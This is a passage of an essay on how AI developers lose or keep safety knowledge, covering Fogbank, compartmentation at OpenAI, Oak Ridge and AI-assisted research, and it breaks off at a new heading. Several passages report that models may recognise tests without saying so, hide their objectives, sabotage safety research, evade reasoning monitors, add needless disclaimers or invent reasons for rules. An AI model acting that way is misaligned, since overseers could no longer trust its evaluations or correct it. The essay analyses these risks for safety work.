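The best-documented case of a weapons skill that lapsed is the production of Fogbank, the code name for a material whose composition and purpose are secret. It is part of the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank until 1989, then shut the production line and kept only a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed new Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, found that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

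The NNSA recognised the danger and made a sensible plan. It would build a new factory early enough to relearn the process, experiment in the pilot plant during construction, and develop a substitute material. But the factory opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. The agency moved the pilot plant's money to other programmes in 2003 and restored some of it in 2004. It set the substitute aside, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record of nuclear tests and partly because it felt sure it could make Fogbank again. It felt sure even though its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

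In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. It declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for its laboratories and factories, but the first refurbished warhead still wasn't ready until September 2008, a year late. According to GAO, the problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant ready while it waited.

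Los Alamos later explained the technical fault in its own journal, which TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new factory's material was purer than the original, and this caused the fault. The original purification had left behind an impurity that slightly changed the material's structure, and a later production step depended on that change. The original makers did not know the impurity mattered, so they had never documented it, tested for it or controlled it. Once the new team understood its role, they worked out how much the material needed and added it in a separate step.

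In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA rejects the popular account that it lost the recipe or forgot how to make the material. It says any new factory for such a complex product would have had difficulties, but concedes that the retirements made the task harder. This is closer to the auditors' account than it sounds. Staff may well have had a recipe they could follow, but it would not have worked because it did not include the impurity. The auditors also attribute the delay to more than lost knowledge, noting that the factory's late opening matches the programme's delay almost exactly.

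Records can therefore omit something essential because nobody knew it was essential. Better record-keeping in the 1980s would have helped with much else, but even a conscientious engineer could not have recorded the need for an impurity that no one had noticed. The retired experts could not have explained its role either. Continuous production would have protected the NNSA better than records or retired experts, because workers using the same equipment and methods would have kept the impurity in the product without knowing it. The Fogbank case is evidence for keeping a skill in use, and much weaker evidence for interviewing each expert at length on their last day of work.

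### The economists' objection

MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that "perhaps" people can never put tacit knowledge into words, in a passage that Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes. In 2000, the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued that much of what scholars call tacit could be written down, and that people leave it unwritten because writing it is not worth it to them. Writing it takes the author's time and sometimes requires inventing a vocabulary for the subject. The benefit grows with the number of people who will use the document and how long it stays accurate.

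An invented example shows how a company can undervalue writing knowledge down. Suppose a researcher would need 20 hours to write an explanation of why a safety monitor works as it does, and the document would save each newcomer four hours. If three newcomers arrive before the monitor becomes obsolete, the document saves only 12 hours, less than it took to write. But suppose there is also a one-in-five chance that the researcher leaves before then, and that colleagues would need 200 hours to work out the reasons without the document. That adds an expected saving of 40 hours, so the document saves 52 hours on average and takes 20 to write. The researcher has little reason to count the 200 hours, since colleagues would spend them after the researcher had left. A manager who took this view would pay for the writing and would not accept that the knowledge is too subtle to write down.

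Cowan, David and Foray also warned that observers can mistake rules that people have absorbed for skill that has never been put into words. A group may work from a shared "codebook", such as a manual or a set of standard models, that its members learned long ago and no longer consult. An outsider sees no documents in use and concludes that the group relies on intuition. The economists saw this as a reason to look for the codebook rather than assume there isn't one.

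Their argument explains part of the laser study well. Laboratories had competitive reasons to publish little, and a detailed article appeared when somebody had a reason to write one. The argument also fits the capacitor problem once somebody had discovered that the length of the wire mattered, because "keep this wire short" is an easy instruction to write. But the argument assumes that potential authors know what to write and only have to decide whether writing it down is worthwhile. The early laser builders and the makers of Fogbank did not know what to write.

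Other scholars objected to the theory itself. Björn Johnson, Edward Lorenz and Bengt-Åke Lundvall replied in 2002 that a written description of a skill is seldom equivalent to the skill, so an organisation that replaces practice with text may lose something even when the text is accurate. Paul Nightingale argued in 2003 that people always need unwritten abilities to understand and apply written instructions. A second manual could explain how to use the first, but readers would need skill to use that one as well. Cowan and colleagues had accepted that a document is useful only to people who can interpret it. The remaining dispute is over how much skill a reader needs and how quickly a newcomer can get it elsewhere. A developer can hire people with the necessary background if it is general training in machine learning, but not if it is five years of work on that company's models, which nobody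 outside the company has.

### Which side fits AI safety work

No AI developer appears to have published a test of how much newcomers can learn from its records without help, so this debate can be applied to AI safety only by argument. Parts of the work clearly favour the economists. Training logs, reward code, data filters and settings are digital, and anyone with access can copy them exactly. The British group that failed to copy a laser could never be sure that its copy was exact, but a computer can confirm in seconds that two files match. If a developer has kept the code and the models it used for grading, a successor can rescore an old transcript and see what the reward favoured. The copied files lack the reasons behind the code, but the people who wrote it often know those reasons and could add them in a few sentences.

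An exact copy can still hide a dependence like the one in Fogbank. For example, a team might improve an old data filter, causing the next model to write shorter reasoning. A monitor that engineers had adjusted to the longer reasoning would then miss more bad behaviour. No document would mention that the monitor depended on the filter, because nobody knew. The Y-12 weapons plant had dismantled its production line, but an AI developer can keep the old filter, train small models with each version, and find out which change caused the trouble. This is a reason to keep working copies of old training systems as well as descriptions of them, although a full-size training run costs far too much to repeat for every question.

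Judging whether to trust an evaluation result fits the sociologists' view better. Suppose a new model scores much better than the last one on a test of deception. The new model may be more honest, it may have recognised the test, or the grading program may have missed a new kind of lie. A checklist can list these possibilities, but it helps much less in deciding whether one slightly odd transcript deserves a week's investigation. A researcher who has seen many tests fail may notice what a newcomer would miss, much as the Canadian physicist noticed the transformer.

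An economist would reply that the researcher could go through a few hundred old transcripts and write a verdict and the reasons beside each. A newcomer could judge each transcript before reading the researcher's verdict, then compare the two. This would probably teach a lot, and it would still work after the researcher left. But new models misbehave in new ways, and the newcomer would have to decide alone which old case a new one resembles.

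A weakness of apprenticeship in this work is that mistakes can go unnoticed. Someone learning to build a laser can switch it on to see whether it works, but someone learning to judge AI models may wait months for an incident that proves a judgement wrong, and may never see one if a model hides its misbehaviour well. In the meantime, the easiest thing to learn is to agree with the teacher, so a long overlap between expert and successor may well pass on the expert's blind spots.

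Passing on knowledge in person also takes up the time of the people a developer can least spare. One of the TEA laser's inventors told Collins that requests to lecture and attend conferences had halted the development programme for a year, in which the inventor travelled 86,000 miles. Teaching a colleague in the same office takes less time, but a successor still needs to make real assessments and have the expert criticise them.

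A developer could test how much teaching adds to written records by running its own version of the laser study. It would choose old evaluations whose flaws were found only later and ask two groups of new staff which results they would trust. Both groups would have all the records from the time, but one would also spend a few weeks with the people who ran the evaluations, who would have to avoid giving away the answers. If both groups found about the same number of flaws, the developer could rely mainly on better records for this kind of judgement. If the taught group did much better, the developer would have good reason to start training successors before anyone resigned.

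## The case for keeping knowledge within small groups

Written records and trained successors both give more people access to knowledge. This worries people who work in security, because everyone who knows a method can leak it, sell it or give it up under threat. They favour compartmentation, which means limiting each piece of information to the people who need it for their work. If only six people at a developer understand its most valuable methods, the company may have arranged this deliberately and with good reason.

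### Why fewer people should know

Suppose that everyone who knows a secret has a one-in-200 chance of giving it away in any year, independently of the others. The chance of a leak that year is about 2.5% with five such people, 22% with 50, and 92% with 500. The one-in-200 figure is invented, but any small risk per person adds up in the same way. Supporters of compartmentation regard a leak as a safety problem as well as a commercial one, since a stolen training method could help a less careful company or a hostile government build a powerful model without the safeguards.

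A rival can also get such knowledge legally by hiring someone who has it. The Brookings commentary from early 2025 put the pay of standout AI researchers at $5 million a year or more, and noted that researchers regularly leave to start companies, some of which compete with their former employer. A researcher who has seen only the data filters takes much less knowledge to the next job than one who has worked on every part of the training process.

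Small groups may also work faster and be easier to hold accountable. A group of five has ten pairs of people who may need to keep each other informed, while a group of 50 has 1,225. If only three people can change the reward code, a manager who finds a fault in it knows whom to ask. Redwood Research's guess that unclear responsibility led to Anthropic's training errors fits this argument. But nobody appears to have published a comparison of small and large safety teams at AI developers, so the claim about speed rests on general reasoning.

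Some barriers to sharing knowledge make safety testing more reliable. Staff who train a model and know the questions in a deception test may unintentionally prepare the model for them. Barriers between reviewers also help keep their errors independent.

None of this justifies relying on one person. If we again assume that departures are independent, and each member of a group has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, a secret with one keeper has a 20% chance of being lost that year. The chance falls to 4% with two keepers and about 0.03% with five, while the yearly risk of a leak rises only from 0.5% with one keeper to 2.5% with five. Beyond five, the company gains almost no protection against departures, but the risk of a leak keeps growing.

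Ordinary security practice also discourages relying on one person. The usual advice for limiting insider threats is to give employees only the access their jobs require, log what they open, remove access they no longer need, and require two people for the most dangerous actions, since someone working alone could do harm unnoticed. Armed forces apply this two-person rule to nuclear weapons. The strongest security argument is therefore for sharing knowledge among several people who can check each other.

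### How OpenAI restricts information

OpenAI is the best-known example of an AI developer restricting knowledge to small groups. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report based on unnamed people close to the company, describes a system called "tenting", in which only employees "read in" to a project may see its code and data. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the code name Strawberry, people on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who had clearance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. The company also put fingerprint scanners on sensitive laboratories, blocked internal systems from connecting to the internet without approval, and kept some systems entirely offline.

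The restrictions slowed work between teams and, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, frustrated some staff and separated even senior people from one another. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", but said access had since become more selective, with more people learning what they needed from a project without learning the rest. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a safety researcher who needs to know one fact about a reward signal must either join the whole project or go without it.

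OpenAI reportedly tightened security faster after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model allegedly trained on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security rather than a response to one incident. Tenting, or keeping knowledge within small groups, protects methods that only employees know. It would have done little to prevent the alleged copying, because outsiders can collect a model's answers by using the public product.

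Other developers may be more open internally. Most technical employees at Anthropic, for instance, could read the full version of its April risk update. Neither company appears to have published its complete rules on who may see what, so outsiders cannot compare them properly.

### The recorder in the conference room

The threat from insiders led to a criminal case in October 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on 30 September in an executive conference room in San Francisco, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, of planting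 the device about two days earlier.

Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, according to the criminal complaint. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI put a camera there after finding the recorder, and that the FBI says the camera filmed Alfozan coming in and checking behind the television. The complaint does not explain what Alfozan might have wanted the recordings for. OpenAI says it has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed source code, customer data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

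Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording conversations, and the trial will begin on 20 January 2027. Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage, although they allege frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

If the allegations are true, the restrictions did some good. An employee who could read the plans at a desk would not have needed to plant a hidden microphone and risk getting caught. The case also shows a limit of keeping secrets unwritten, since people still have to discuss them and a recorder can capture what they say. But one prosecution can't show how common insider theft is. It also doesn't support hiding a model's training history from the people who assess its safety, since nobody has accused a safety researcher of planting the device.

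### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

The same week, a dispute over confidentiality at OpenAI did involve safety researchers. The company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the end of September. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

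OpenAI's first statement accused the three dismissed researchers of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of clear violations, but it did not specify them or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. On 9 October it said publicly that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

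In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter sent to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak says that OpenAI's reason, given only verbally, was the way he had communicated with METR, and he responds that "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

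In Wang's case, by contrast, OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and she says the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and, by her account, told the executive within minutes. If this is right, the company did not follow the routine advice to withdraw access an employee no longer needs.

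Outsiders can't settle the dispute while OpenAI keeps the alleged violations private. The three researchers concede that the company was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. Employees and managers could therefore have understood the same rule differently, which may explain part of the dispute. The researchers also fear that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have no systematic evidence of this, but it is plausible, because employees who can't tell which conversations might get them fired will probably avoid some that the rules allow.

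The letter asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A supporter of compartmentation could agree, because limiting information to those who need it works only if people know who needs it. The letter also contains some evidence in favour of secrecy. In September, The Information published an article about supposed new model architectures whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. The researchers deny leaking the story and say it undermined their efforts to get companies to agree to limit such designs.

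For key-person dependence, how the three left matters as much as why. Korbak had been working on why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor. He says that he learned in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. Companies have good reason to cut off access quickly when they suspect a breach, but doing so leaves no time for a handover. Any understanding that Korbak had not written down or shared with colleagues left with him, though how much is not public. Balesni also worked on the readability of reasoning, so a single decision removed two people with related expertise. Members of a small team often leave together, so the figure of 0.03% for a group of five can understate the risk.

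### Unsafe uranium at Oak Ridge

The classic objection to compartmentation comes from the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled visiting Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where a plant was separating uranium 235, the kind needed for a bomb. The Army wanted the knowledge of the scientists designing the weapon to stay at Los Alamos. Senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not exactly how the bomb worked, and those under them did not know what the work was for.

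Los Alamos had sent written instructions for measuring how much uranium 235 a sample contained, but the Oak Ridge staff kept getting it wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why. While walking through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution, and when he asked, they said they would handle the purified material the same way.

The Army had considered the danger. It knew how much uranium a bomb needed, which Feynman recalled as about 20 kilograms, and believed the plant would never hold that much purified uranium. But its officers did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them far more likely to split uranium atoms. Feynman estimated that in water, a hundredth as much uranium could start a chain reaction and release enough radiation to kill people nearby.

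Feynman went to Oak Ridge with calculations of how much material staff could safely keep together. The storage was worse than Segrè had reported, because he had noticed many boxes in one room but missed others on the far side of the same wall. The simple physical remedy was to add cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and to space the boxes further apart.

A colonel wanted Feynman to give the plant the safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman objected that people could not obey "a bunch of rules unless they understand how it works". On Oppenheimer's advice, he also warned that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the workers were told the physics. The Army gave way and let him explain the dangers, according to Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman*.

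Feynman thought that rules were not enough. Workers told only to limit the number of boxes in each room could have obeyed and still built up a dangerous quantity on both sides of a wall, because neutrons pass through walls. Someone who knows this can apply it to a room that whoever wrote the rules never saw.

Feynman told the story years later to entertain an audience, and he is its hero, so his claim that the plant would otherwise have blown up deserves some caution. In the same talk, he also describes secrecy working badly. After the war, a colleague at Los Alamos who was reviewing documents for release grew tired of walking to the guarded library. He had every document copied and kept the copies in nine filing cabinets in his office, all with the same combination. Feynman guessed the combination, which came from a well-known mathematical constant. Because the rule was inconvenient, the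 project ended up with a second, poorly protected set of its secrets. The barriers between sites also didn't stop Klaus Fuchs from describing the bomb to the Soviet Union, because he worked at Los Alamos and was entitled to know about it.

### Sharing safety facts while protecting the recipe

Supporters of compartmentation can reasonably argue that the Army withheld too much at Oak Ridge. The plant's staff needed to know how neutrons behave in water, but they did not need the design of the bomb. An AI developer could likewise tell all its technical staff what might make a model dangerous or a test misleading, while restricting the details that would help a rival reproduce the model.

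Much of a model's training history is more useful to safety assessors than to competitors. Knowing that reward code could read Mythos Preview's chain of thought helps an assessor decide how far to trust the model's reasoning, but it would teach a competitor almost nothing about how to build a better model. The same is true of the honesty reward that led to the model's needless disclaimers. Developers could share most reports of this kind throughout the company at little risk.

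Safety knowledge is harder to separate from trade secrets when someone asks how much an error mattered. To estimate the effect of the exposed reasoning, a researcher would want to know which reward functions received it, how heavily each counted and at what stage of training it ran. Those details come close to revealing how the model was trained. If a new architecture made a model both more capable and harder to monitor, its design could be both the company's most valuable secret and the explanation its safety staff most needed. Management could announce that monitoring had become less reliable without revealing why, but researchers who knew only that much would struggle to find a remedy.

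Somebody also has to decide which facts concern safety, and that person may not know enough to judge. Army officers kept the bomb's physics from Oak Ridge partly because they did not realise that it affected the storage of uranium. The makers of Fogbank, the secret warhead material, would have had no reason to put an impurity on a list of safety facts. Colleagues outside the restricted group might recognise the importance of a detail, but they cannot ask for it if they have never heard of it.

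A developer can reduce this problem by giving a few safety reviewers access to everything, including the recipe, and letting them decide what others should hear. Outside evaluators could do part of the job. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's. But if only these reviewers can see everything, they become key people themselves. With only one reviewer, the company would be protecting its methods by making its safety depend on a single person. It would need at least two or three reviewers who are independent enough to disagree.

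### When restriction costs more than it saves

The value of a restriction depends on how much it lowers the risk of a leak, how much it raises the risk that staff miss a dangerous fault, and how harmful each would be. In the earlier invented example, reducing a group from 50 people to five cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 22% to 2.5%. If the smaller group also raises the chance of missing a serious fault from 5% to 8%, the restriction does more good than harm unless a missed fault is more than about 6.5 times as bad as a leak. No developer has published real figures for these risks and harms, though developers could collect some useful evidence.

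Incident reviews are the obvious first place to look for evidence on whether compartmentation causes harm. After each serious error, investigators could ask whether anyone in the company knew how to prevent it, and whether an access rule kept that knowledge from the person who needed it. The Anthropic errors would probably not count against compartmentation, since haste and unclear responsibility seem to explain them better. A series of incidents like Oak Ridge, in which one team knew of a danger and could not tell another, would be strong evidence against it.

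A company could also let fully cleared reviewers repeat safety assessments that colleagues had made with limited access to information. The restrictions would be doing little harm if the extra access rarely changed a conclusion, but they would be reducing safety if it often revealed a flaw, even if no accident had yet happened. Records of access requests would also show how long safety staff waited for information and whether a model was released before they received it.

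To judge how much secrecy helps, the company would examine where known leaks and attempted thefts started. Restricting safety staff's access does little if most losses come through hacked systems, departing executives or people who would have to be in even the smallest group. It helps more if leaks often come from employees with wide access they did not need. The harm from a leak is harder to estimate, because a company may never learn who used a stolen method. Developers can therefore easily overstate the value of secrecy, and they also have a commercial reason to do so.

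## The case that AI systems will hold the knowledge

Documentation, apprenticeship and small groups are all ways of managing knowledge that people hold. A newer view is that people soon won't need to hold it. An AI system with access to a developer's code, logs and messages could explain any part of them to a newcomer at any hour, and would still be available after the experts left. On this view, dependence on a few experts is temporary, and better models will end it sooner than any programme for training deputies.

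### How much of the work AI already does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Infobae reported in October that Anthropic's share-offering document put the figure for September at over 90% of code contributions.

Claude's part in research is growing too. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from about 1% early in the year, and collaborates with people on more than 90% of it. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part that Anthropic measured. The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) and is based on ratings from the company's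 own models.

The evidence from other companies is less complete. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026) includes an estimate that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October, covered in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and that it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. By late November, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

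Anthropic's staff use Claude to explain code as well as write it. In an August 2025 survey, 42% of the engineers and researchers who replied said they used Claude every day to help them understand existing code. Claude can also find the cause of a failure when nobody remembers it. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

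Anthropic chose this example, and a crash is an unusually easy fault to work on because everyone can see it and the jobs run again once it is fixed. If a reward signal is slowly training a model to hide its reasoning, nothing crashes, and a wrong explanation may look as good as the right one.

### What a model can recover from the records

Suppose a newcomer asks why a reward function ignores part of each transcript. A model with full access would find the code and work out what it does. It would then search the version history for the change that introduced the rule, which gives a date, an author and the earlier version. It would search messages, tickets and experiment results from around that date for discussion of the change. If it found no explanation, it could run the old and new versions on saved transcripts and compare the scores. A person could do the same, but it might take days,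 and a busy newcomer would probably ask a colleague or give up.

The same ability would help with knowledge that is split among teams. For example, a model could check Anthropic's training logs every night against the company's stated practice of keeping the chain of thought out of training. Someone at the company would still have to think of assigning the job, but it would no longer require an engineer's time.

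Ordinary work with AI agents also produces more written records. An engineer who once corrected a data filter without comment now has to tell an agent what is wrong with it, and the company can keep that instruction. Over time, the logs should come to include some of the reasons that people used to keep in their heads.

But a model can recover only what left a trace. If a researcher says over lunch that a test result looks too good and then approves it anyway, the records contain the approval but not the doubt. A model would report more confidence than the staff had. Decisions to leave something alone are also easy to lose. For example, Anthropic chose not to patch its models' whistleblowing, and no line of code records that choice. Unless somebody wrote down the reason, a later reader would find only that nobody had fixed the behaviour.

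Language models also tend to fill such gaps. A model that finds no recorded reason for a rule may infer a sensible one and present it as the actual reason. The developer can reduce this risk by requiring the model to link every reason it gives to a record and to label every guess clearly. A model may also misread complete records. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026), for example, presents evidence that coding agents can struggle to understand code.

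One engineer in Anthropic's survey called the missing background the "cold start problem", meaning "intrinsic information that I just have about how my team's code base works". The engineer did the job without Claude because explaining this background would have taken longer. Newer models are better at working out such information from the code, but even improved models will not be able to recover conversations that nobody recorded.

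A developer could record and transcribe its meetings to capture more of these conversations. This might backfire, because people who know their words will be kept permanently may keep their doubts to themselves, especially after the dismissals at OpenAI. The archive would also be an obvious target for theft, and so would a model that had read everything. To preserve compartmentation, the model would have to answer each employee using only the records that employee may see. A safety researcher without clearance for a project would get an incomplete answer and might not be able to tell.

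### The fear that nobody will understand

Critics of this view fear that soon no one will hold the knowledge that a few people hold now. Anthropic raised a version of this concern in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to offer shares to the public. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company warned that its models write much of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Misaligned models could therefore undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. Anthropic added that models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

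Companies selling shares have legal reasons to list every possible risk, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely the harm is. It does show that Anthropic considers the harm a real possibility. The company also expects to rely on its models more. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI build its successors, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this.

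In an April 2026 safety research experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, so any lessons from their failed attempts are in their logs. A human researcher who had spent months on the same dead ends would remember some of them and recognise them in the next project.

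*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) has more direct evidence of how staff get knowledge from each other. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using its coding tool. One employee sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude. Another said Claude had cut their dependence on their team by 80%, but the remaining 20% was crucial. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, but accepted that they got better answers and learned faster. About half of the interviewees saw no change in how their teams worked together.

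When a newcomer asks a colleague a question, the newcomer learns who knows the subject, and the colleague learns what newcomers don't know. If routine questions go to Claude instead, senior staff may be less likely to notice that nobody else remembers why an early monitor works as it does. Some employees also described a "paradox of supervision", in which checking Claude's work requires skills they practise less because Claude does the work.

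The survey has weaknesses. The replies were not anonymous, people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer, and the staff were using models that are now more than a year old. But more recent comments from employees are similar. One employee, describing days when everything broke, told Anthropic in 2026, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

### What programmers learn when AI helps

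Controlled experiments can test this worry better than staff opinions can. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 mostly junior software engineers learned Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two features with it. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and produce the right answer on request, and the rest had none. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. The AI group finished the coding about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily have been chance.

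How people used the assistant seemed to affect how much they learned. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, four people who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. Two others had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who learned more may already have been more curious.

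*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand a program they have just made with AI. In the experiment, 54 computer science students built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and the others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent group built better games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. When they later had to extend the game without the agent, most of their advantage disappeared.

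With the agent, novices' games were as accurate as those of more skilled students, but the novices understood them less. A manager at an AI developer could miss a similar difference in understanding, because two people may both deliver a working safety monitor when only one of them could repair it. If the company assumes both understand the monitor, it will think it has a backup when it depends on one person. Truck-factor algorithms have the same problem because they usually infer who knows a piece of code from who wrote it.

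*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) found smaller differences among 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each person wrote one short program alone and another with AI, then looked for errors that the experimenters had planted in both. On average, they found 11% more errors in the code they had written alone and worked 20% faster on it. Only 36% reported understanding that code better, so some people may not notice what they have failed to learn. The paper also reviews earlier work with mixed results, including an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension.

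Reading the code may help. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) studied 33 students whose agents wrote both the specification and the program. Those who had read more of the agent's code felt more strongly that it was theirs. Fewer than half agreed that they noticed when the agent departed from the specification.

These experiments mostly involved students or junior staff, small programs and models far weaker than today's. They measured understanding after an hour or so, whereas safety staff build theirs over years. They are therefore weak evidence about experts at AI developers, none of whom appear to have taken part in a comparable test. They do support the narrower claim that people can produce working code with AI without learning how that code works.

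Some engineers think it matters little if people lose this knowledge. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, and most have forgotten how without any harm, because higher-level languages do it for them. But a compiler, which translates such a language for the machine, follows fixed rules that many people have tested over decades. An AI agent may do the same task differently each time, and people check its safety work because its aims might be wrong.

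Companies outside the leading AI labs already report "comprehension debt", in which teams knowingly accept code before they can explain or safely change it (*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, 2026). One developer said that when a bug appeared, "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it." The team then depends on having a trustworthy AI system available. This is awkward for a safety team, which may need to diagnose a fault just after discovering that it should stop using the model that wrote the code.

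### Reading a model's internals without an expert

Few people can interpret the computations inside a large model, and demand for their skill is rising. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers who want to know what such a model was considering will often have to interpret its internal computations.

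Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining how models work by breaking them into understandable parts. That has proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes work that can help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains. If the specialists do not expect a full explanation soon, a developer cannot replace them with a written one.

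A more promising substitute for their skill is a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy is given a list of numbers that represents the model's state at some moment and describes that state in words. The second uses only that description to estimate the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the estimates are close to the originals, so the description has to contain much of the same information.

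In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers also gave the tool to AI agents that were investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misbehave. This suggests that a developer that has lost part of a model's training history can sometimes fill the gaps by studying the finished model. But the researchers had planted a particular fault for the agents to find, and an unplanned one may be harder to recognise.

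The tool lets far more people look inside a model, since anyone can read a sentence, but it is harder to judge whether the sentence is true. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward honest or clear descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with independent methods, which still takes specialists. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence. For now, more people can do the routine reading, but the difficult cases still need roughly the same few experts.

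That could change if models turn out to be simpler inside than most researchers have assumed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that most neurons, the basic units of a network, are understandable, and that researchers can therefore study them directly, using large numbers of AI agents to test explanations. If this is right, agents could do much of the specialists' work. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. Even with a list of what each neuron does, somebody would still have to decide whether the whole model is safe.

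### Asking a model about its successor

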